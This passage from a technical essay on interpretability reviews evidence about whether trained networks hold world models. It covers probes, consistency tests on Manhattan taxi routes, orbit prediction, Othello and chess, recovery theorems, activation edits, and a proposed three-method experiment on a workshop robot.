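| LeWM, one image and speeds | 1.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

In the second row, the agent succeeds and a probe recovers the speeds accurately, but the agent's predictions 30 steps ahead are almost useless. In the fourth row, the predictions are good but the agent fails, partly because swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

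Probes for the state can't establish whether an agent models transitions accurately. In a further test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner a perfect simulator, then added noise to its transitions while leaving the record of the state intact. The planner's reward fell, even though the probes still recovered the state perfectly.

These results are consistent with the theorems, because an agent with one task can succeed without an accurate model of everything around it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 may rely on task-specific shortcuts, or may hold the missing information in the parts that choose actions and estimate rewards. The second possibility would fit the accurate models that Letcher and colleagues recovered from Q-values.

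### Which results bear on the theorems?

| Network | What it learned to do | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Predict legal moves | The state of the board |
| Chess language model | Predict the moves people made | The state of the board and the players' skill |
| Llama-2 | Predict text | Fixed facts about places and dates |
| Shai and colleagues' networks | Predict symbols | Beliefs about a hidden state |
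| Leela Chess Zero | Match the results of a search | Future moves |
| Sokoban agent | Solve levels | A plan |
| TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 | Earn reward at one task | The state, with often inaccurate dynamics |

The theorems are about agents that do well at many goals, so they don't apply to the networks in the first four rows. The findings from those networks support a separate claim, that learning to predict a sequence can produce a usable record of the situation that generated the sequence.

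The Sokoban agent comes closer to meeting the theorems' condition. It has one kind of goal, but each level puts the boxes, walls and targets in different places while the rules stay the same. Its plans depend on what its pushes will do, and editing those plans changes its behaviour. So the agent, though trained without a model, predicts consequences and acts on the predictions, which the theorems can't establish.

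However, the probes recover the agent's plan for where to push each box, not a transition table that covers what would happen if it pushed the box somewhere else. An observer can't run the recovery procedure on this agent, because it doesn't take instructions and the procedure requires giving it diagnostic goals. Sokoban also has no randomness, so every entry in its transition table is zero or one, and there are no probabilities like the robot's 0.3 to find. A more direct test would need a model-free agent that follows many different instructions in a world with some randomness. Researchers could then compute a probability from its choices, look for the same number in its activations, and see whether changing that number changes what the agent does when it gets a new goal.

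## What do success, consistency tests and probes each miss?

A network can predict directions almost perfectly and still produce an incoherent map of the place they describe. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this with taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the directions between them, such as "north, north-east, east", and the network learned to predict the next direction.

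"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" trained one network on shortest taxi routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances, and one on random walks. Given new origins and destinations, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations with at least 91% accuracy.

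### Same place, different directions

Checking one step at a time is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

Their own tests use longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. If the intersection or destination differs, some continuation should be possible after only one of the routes, though it may be several turns long. The tests count a continuation as allowed by the network if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

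| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Treats equivalent routes alike | Finds continuations that separate different situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect the training data. Nothing in a training set of only shortest routes would teach a network to give a legal but roundabout turn even a 1% chance. But the training data doesn't explain why the network treated equivalent routes differently, since the shortest route onward from an intersection is the same however the taxi got there.

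Vafa and colleagues then drew a map from the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. They kept the intersections in their true places and added a false street only when they couldn't draw a route without one. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

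When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by a detour (another legal turn), the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 69%. The training routes average about 40 turns, so at most about a third of the routes should have had a detour, and the network apparently failed on nearly all of those. The random-walk network was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were still valid when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

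A driver who gets lost after a detour may have a bad map, or may have lost their place on a good one. The shortest-route network would presumably find a route as reliably as before if it were given the taxi's new position as a fresh origin. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) supports this distinction. Its analysis of the random-walk network's internals finds a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan, although the map drawn from the network's routes was tangled. The paper suggests looking separately at how a network represents the streets, tracks its position and uses both to choose a turn. Analyses of the internals and the routes can therefore differ without either being wrong.

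The incoherence also depends on the training method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Of the four training methods the paper compared, this one scored highest on treating equivalent routes alike (0.71), and it produced a more consistent map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improves both this score and the handling of detours.

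The 2024 tests showed a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can't use that figure to judge current models.

### Orbits without gravity

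In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns the laws behind them. They trained it on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law on all five, so the examples contained enough information to recover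 it.

This approach, called an *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task, rather than reading its activations. In a small version of the force test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received ten true values per solar system and also made mostly poor predictions, though the prompt didn't identify the values as forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and the network began training with no information about which symbols stood for nearby values. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and the network needs accurate positions to calculate distances and forces.

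Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with continuous numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What the network learned depended on how many positions it could take as input at once. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
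| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. With two positions, it can't do this reliably and has to use something close to Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The acceleration is the only difficult part of this formula, so it isn't surprising that a probe finds the force. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A network can therefore predict more accurately while representing the mechanism less precisely.

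### Local rules in Othello and chess

In earlier experiments, researchers read the state of the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT's activations and changed its moves by editing this internal record. But the network seems to build the record from many local rules rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. One neuron activates when a player has just taken square A4 and squares B4 and C4 already hold discs. It pushes the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers must correct the error. About 600 other neurons each detect patterns that make one particular move legal, and some neurons respond mainly to how far the game has gone.

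Othello-GPT's use of local rules doesn't show that it lacks a record of the board. The network has too few layers to replay a game move by move, so it has to do many checks in parallel. An ordinary program for listing legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and it still represents the board. The local rules do give a reason to doubt how the network will behave in positions they handle badly.

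Vafa and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that a network may not rely on such a record when it learns something new. They took networks trained on Othello and gave them 100 examples of a new task, whose answers were arbitrary but depended only on the board. The networks tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. A network trained to output the board itself often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

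Their measure seems to miss part of what the networks learned, though. A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on whether it gives the same answer for the same board, no better than an untrained one (0.708). But when they trained both to say which colour had more discs, the first was right 95.6% of the time and the second 75.4%, so learning to predict moves had evidently taught the first something useful about the board.

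Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, look for mistakes more aggressively. They trained 24 networks on chess games and had a program play White against each one, using only legal moves, until the network made an illegal reply or the game ended. Unlike the taxi tests, this needs no probability cutoff, since a single illegal move proves that a network doesn't always follow the rules. None of the 24 passed. The results for a network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games show how much the opponent matters:

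| How White chooses its moves | Games in which the network makes an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The move the network rates most likely | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| The move that most increases the probability of an illegal reply | 97% |

In another version, White chose the moves that made a board-state probe least accurate. This worked less well than moving at random against every network trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state their probes extract has no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. But their probes read the last layer, where almost no computation remains that a record of the board could influence. The successful edits to Othello-GPT also changed earlier layers, so the two results conflict less directly than they seem to.

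### Why the theorems still hold

The recovery theorems are about agents that reach goals, but most of these networks predict sequences. High accuracy at single steps is also much easier to achieve than a low rate of failure at reaching goals. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 critical steps in a row only 37% of the time, and the 99% may be an average over familiar situations.

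The taxi network is a harder case because it receives a destination and chooses turns to reach it. It nearly always succeeds, but the map drawn from its routes is impossible. This is consistent with the theorem because "eventually reach this intersection" is a goal of depth one. The error bound has n − 1 in its denominator, where n is the goal's depth, so the bound is infinite at depth one.

At greater depths, the theorem would demand a lot from a taxi network. Every turn in the simulated city has a definite result, so the recovered probabilities would be exact for any failure rate below one. A single trial is enough, with a goal of depth three. An observer could set this goal:

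- signal left now, then at some point head north from intersection A and arrive at B; or
- signal right now, then at some point head north from A and arrive anywhere other than B.

One of these goals is impossible, so an agent with a failure rate below one must choose the other. If a network chose the possible goal for every street, an observer could draw the exact map from its signals. The taxi network can't take such goals as input, and its training didn't require it to handle them.

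The theorem also doesn't cover cases where someone else changes the agent's actions. It compares how often the agent and the best policy succeed from each starting state when they choose every action themselves. A network could do well from every intersection and still lose track of its location when someone else changes one of its turns.

Planets take no actions, so the orbit network never had to learn what an action would do. An agent that could steer a spacecraft to many different targets would need to predict the effect of firing the engine, because a prediction that continued the old ellipse would be wrong as soon as the engine fired. Lu and colleagues add that even an agent that acts can succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment that don't affect its tasks.

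### What each method can miss

Suppose the maintenance robot correctly stores a 30% success rate for repairs on the older machine, but a fault makes it light the green lamp for every bet. An observer estimating the success rate from its choices would get zero, while a probe might find the stored 30%. Leela's "forgotten" chess puzzles are a real example, because the network represented the winning line but played something else.

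A probe can also miss information that an agent's choices reveal. The robot that votes using its log of past repairs makes choices that reveal the figure of 30%, but no activation holds that figure. Conversely, a probe might read the workshop's humidity perfectly from a robot whose decisions never depend on it.

| Method | Access needed | What it recovers | What the researcher supplies | Guarantee | Typical error |
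|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Results of tasks | A score | A way to judge success | None about a model | Mistaking a shortcut for knowledge |
| Consistency test | Outputs, often with their probabilities | Whether the network keeps track of the situation | The true rules | A failure proves an inconsistency under the test's definitions | Penalising a network for avoiding legal but bad moves |
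| Recovery from choices | Answers to chosen goals | Transition probabilities | A list of states and actions | An error bound, if the failure rate is low enough | Underestimating an agent that plans badly |
| Recovery from Q-values | Q-values and policy | Transition probabilities | The rewards | Exact, with correct values and suitable goals | Filling gaps with the observer's first guess |
| Probe | Activations | A property the researcher chose | Labelled examples | None | Finding information the network doesn't use |
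| Activation edit | Control over activations | Whether a representation affects behaviour | A probe or other source of edits, and the expected response | None | Changing something else by accident |

Recovery from Q-values, the method of Letcher and colleagues, falls between the others in the access it requires.

Researchers may have to retrain a probe whenever the network's weights or its environment change, whereas the procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's choices stays the same. But probes can find things that no theorem yet covers, such as the chess language model's estimate of the players' skill.

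### Is it circular to edit the activations?

Researchers often edit a network's activations and count it as evidence of a world model if the network's behaviour changes as though the world had changed. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning. In their view, requiring the right response amounts to assuming that the agent does well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had already proved that such an agent must have a causal world model, so researchers would be assuming the model they are trying to find.

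The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the experiment tests for the right response and doesn't assume it. The network can fail, as BAGEL did when edits based on a nearly perfect probe had no selective effect. Evidence isn't circular just because it implies the conclusion. In the recovery theorem, for example, success at the diagnostic goals implies that the policy encodes a model, but testing whether an agent succeeds isn't circular.

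The objection also overstates what an edit tests. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about changes to how the environment works, such as a nerve block that stops pain whatever would normally have caused it. Most edits only change the agent's record of the present situation. The building controller, for example, follows a three-line list, heating on cold days and cooling on hot ones. If an engineer changes its stored reading from "cold" to "hot", it starts to cool, which would be the right response to a hot day. It passes the test without a causal model, so the test can't depend on assuming that the agent has one. Such an edit is therefore also weaker evidence for a causal model than Richens and colleagues' objection implies.

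Their warning does apply to some ways of running these experiments. If researchers try many layers and strengths and report only the edit that worked, they got the expected response partly by searching for it. If they blame every failure on the edit, no result could count against the model. They can avoid most of these problems by choosing the edit in advance, testing it on new cases and comparing it with random edits of the same size.

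Claims about an agent's beliefs also assume that it acts sensibly on them. We need this assumption to say that the edited robot now "believes" an engineer has arrived. Richens and colleagues make a similar assumption when they adapt their theorem to recover an agent's own model instead of the true probabilities.

### One agent, three methods

A single experiment could compare recovery from choices, a consistency test and a probe followed by edits. Researchers would train an agent by trial and error, without a model, to follow multi-step instructions in a simulated workshop. The workshop would have 200 machines, each with its own success rate for repairs. The rates must vary because if every repair worked 30% of the time, a probe could learn to output 30% for every input without using the activations.

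After training, the researchers would change the success rates of 20 machines without telling the agent or letting it practise, so that its knowledge of them was out of date. They would then carry out three tests:

- **Choices.** They set the agent bets on the next 100 repairs of each machine and estimate the rate from where it switches lamps. For a perfect agent, the estimate is off by at most 0.05. The simulator also lets them compute the best policy, and hence the agent's true failure rate.
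- **Consistency.** They bring the agent to the same situation by different routes, sometimes moving it partway through a task, and check whether it makes the same bets.
- **Probe and edits.** They fit a linear probe for the success rate on 130 of the 180 unchanged machines and test it on the other 50, with shuffled rates and an untrained network as controls. They then edit the activations for a machine so that the reading goes from 0.3 to 0.6. The agent should switch lamps near 60 successes instead of 30, and it should become more willing to attempt a repair when it gets a new kind of goal.

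On the unchanged machines, the main patterns would have these explanations:

| Bets | After different routes | Probe and edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Same bets | Accurate reading; edits change bets and plans for new goals | The agent holds the rates in a form it can use for many tasks |
| Accurate | Same bets | Accurate reading; edits change only the bets | The agent has a separate store of knowledge for betting |
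| Accurate | Same bets | No accurate reading | The knowledge is spread through the policy, or the probe looked in the wrong place |
| Accurate only without interruptions | Different bets | Accurate reading | The agent knows the rates but loses track of its situation |
| Inaccurate | Same bets | Accurate reading; edits change the bets | The agent knows the rates but uses them badly |
| Inaccurate | Same bets | Accurate reading; edits change nothing | The network contains the information but doesn't use it here |

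If the agent fails all three tests, it probably hasn't learned the rates, although it might hold them in a form that none of the tests can detect. Even the results in the first row wouldn't prove that the agent plans by imagining the results of its actions. Proving this would take a test like the one on Leela, in which researchers looked for representations of future moves inside the network and checked whether they affected its present move.

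The 20 changed machines would show whether the methods detect the agent's knowledge or just the facts. Suppose repairs on one of them worked 60% of the time during training and now work 30% of the time. If the bets and the probe both give 0.6, they have found the same false belief. The researchers fitted the probe on other machines, so it could only have got the old figure from the agent's activations. The researchers could then edit those activations so that the probe gives 0.3. If the agent relies on that representation, its failure rate on bets about the machine should fall. The simulator would measure this improvement, so the result wouldn't depend on anyone's view of how a network with a world model ought to respond.
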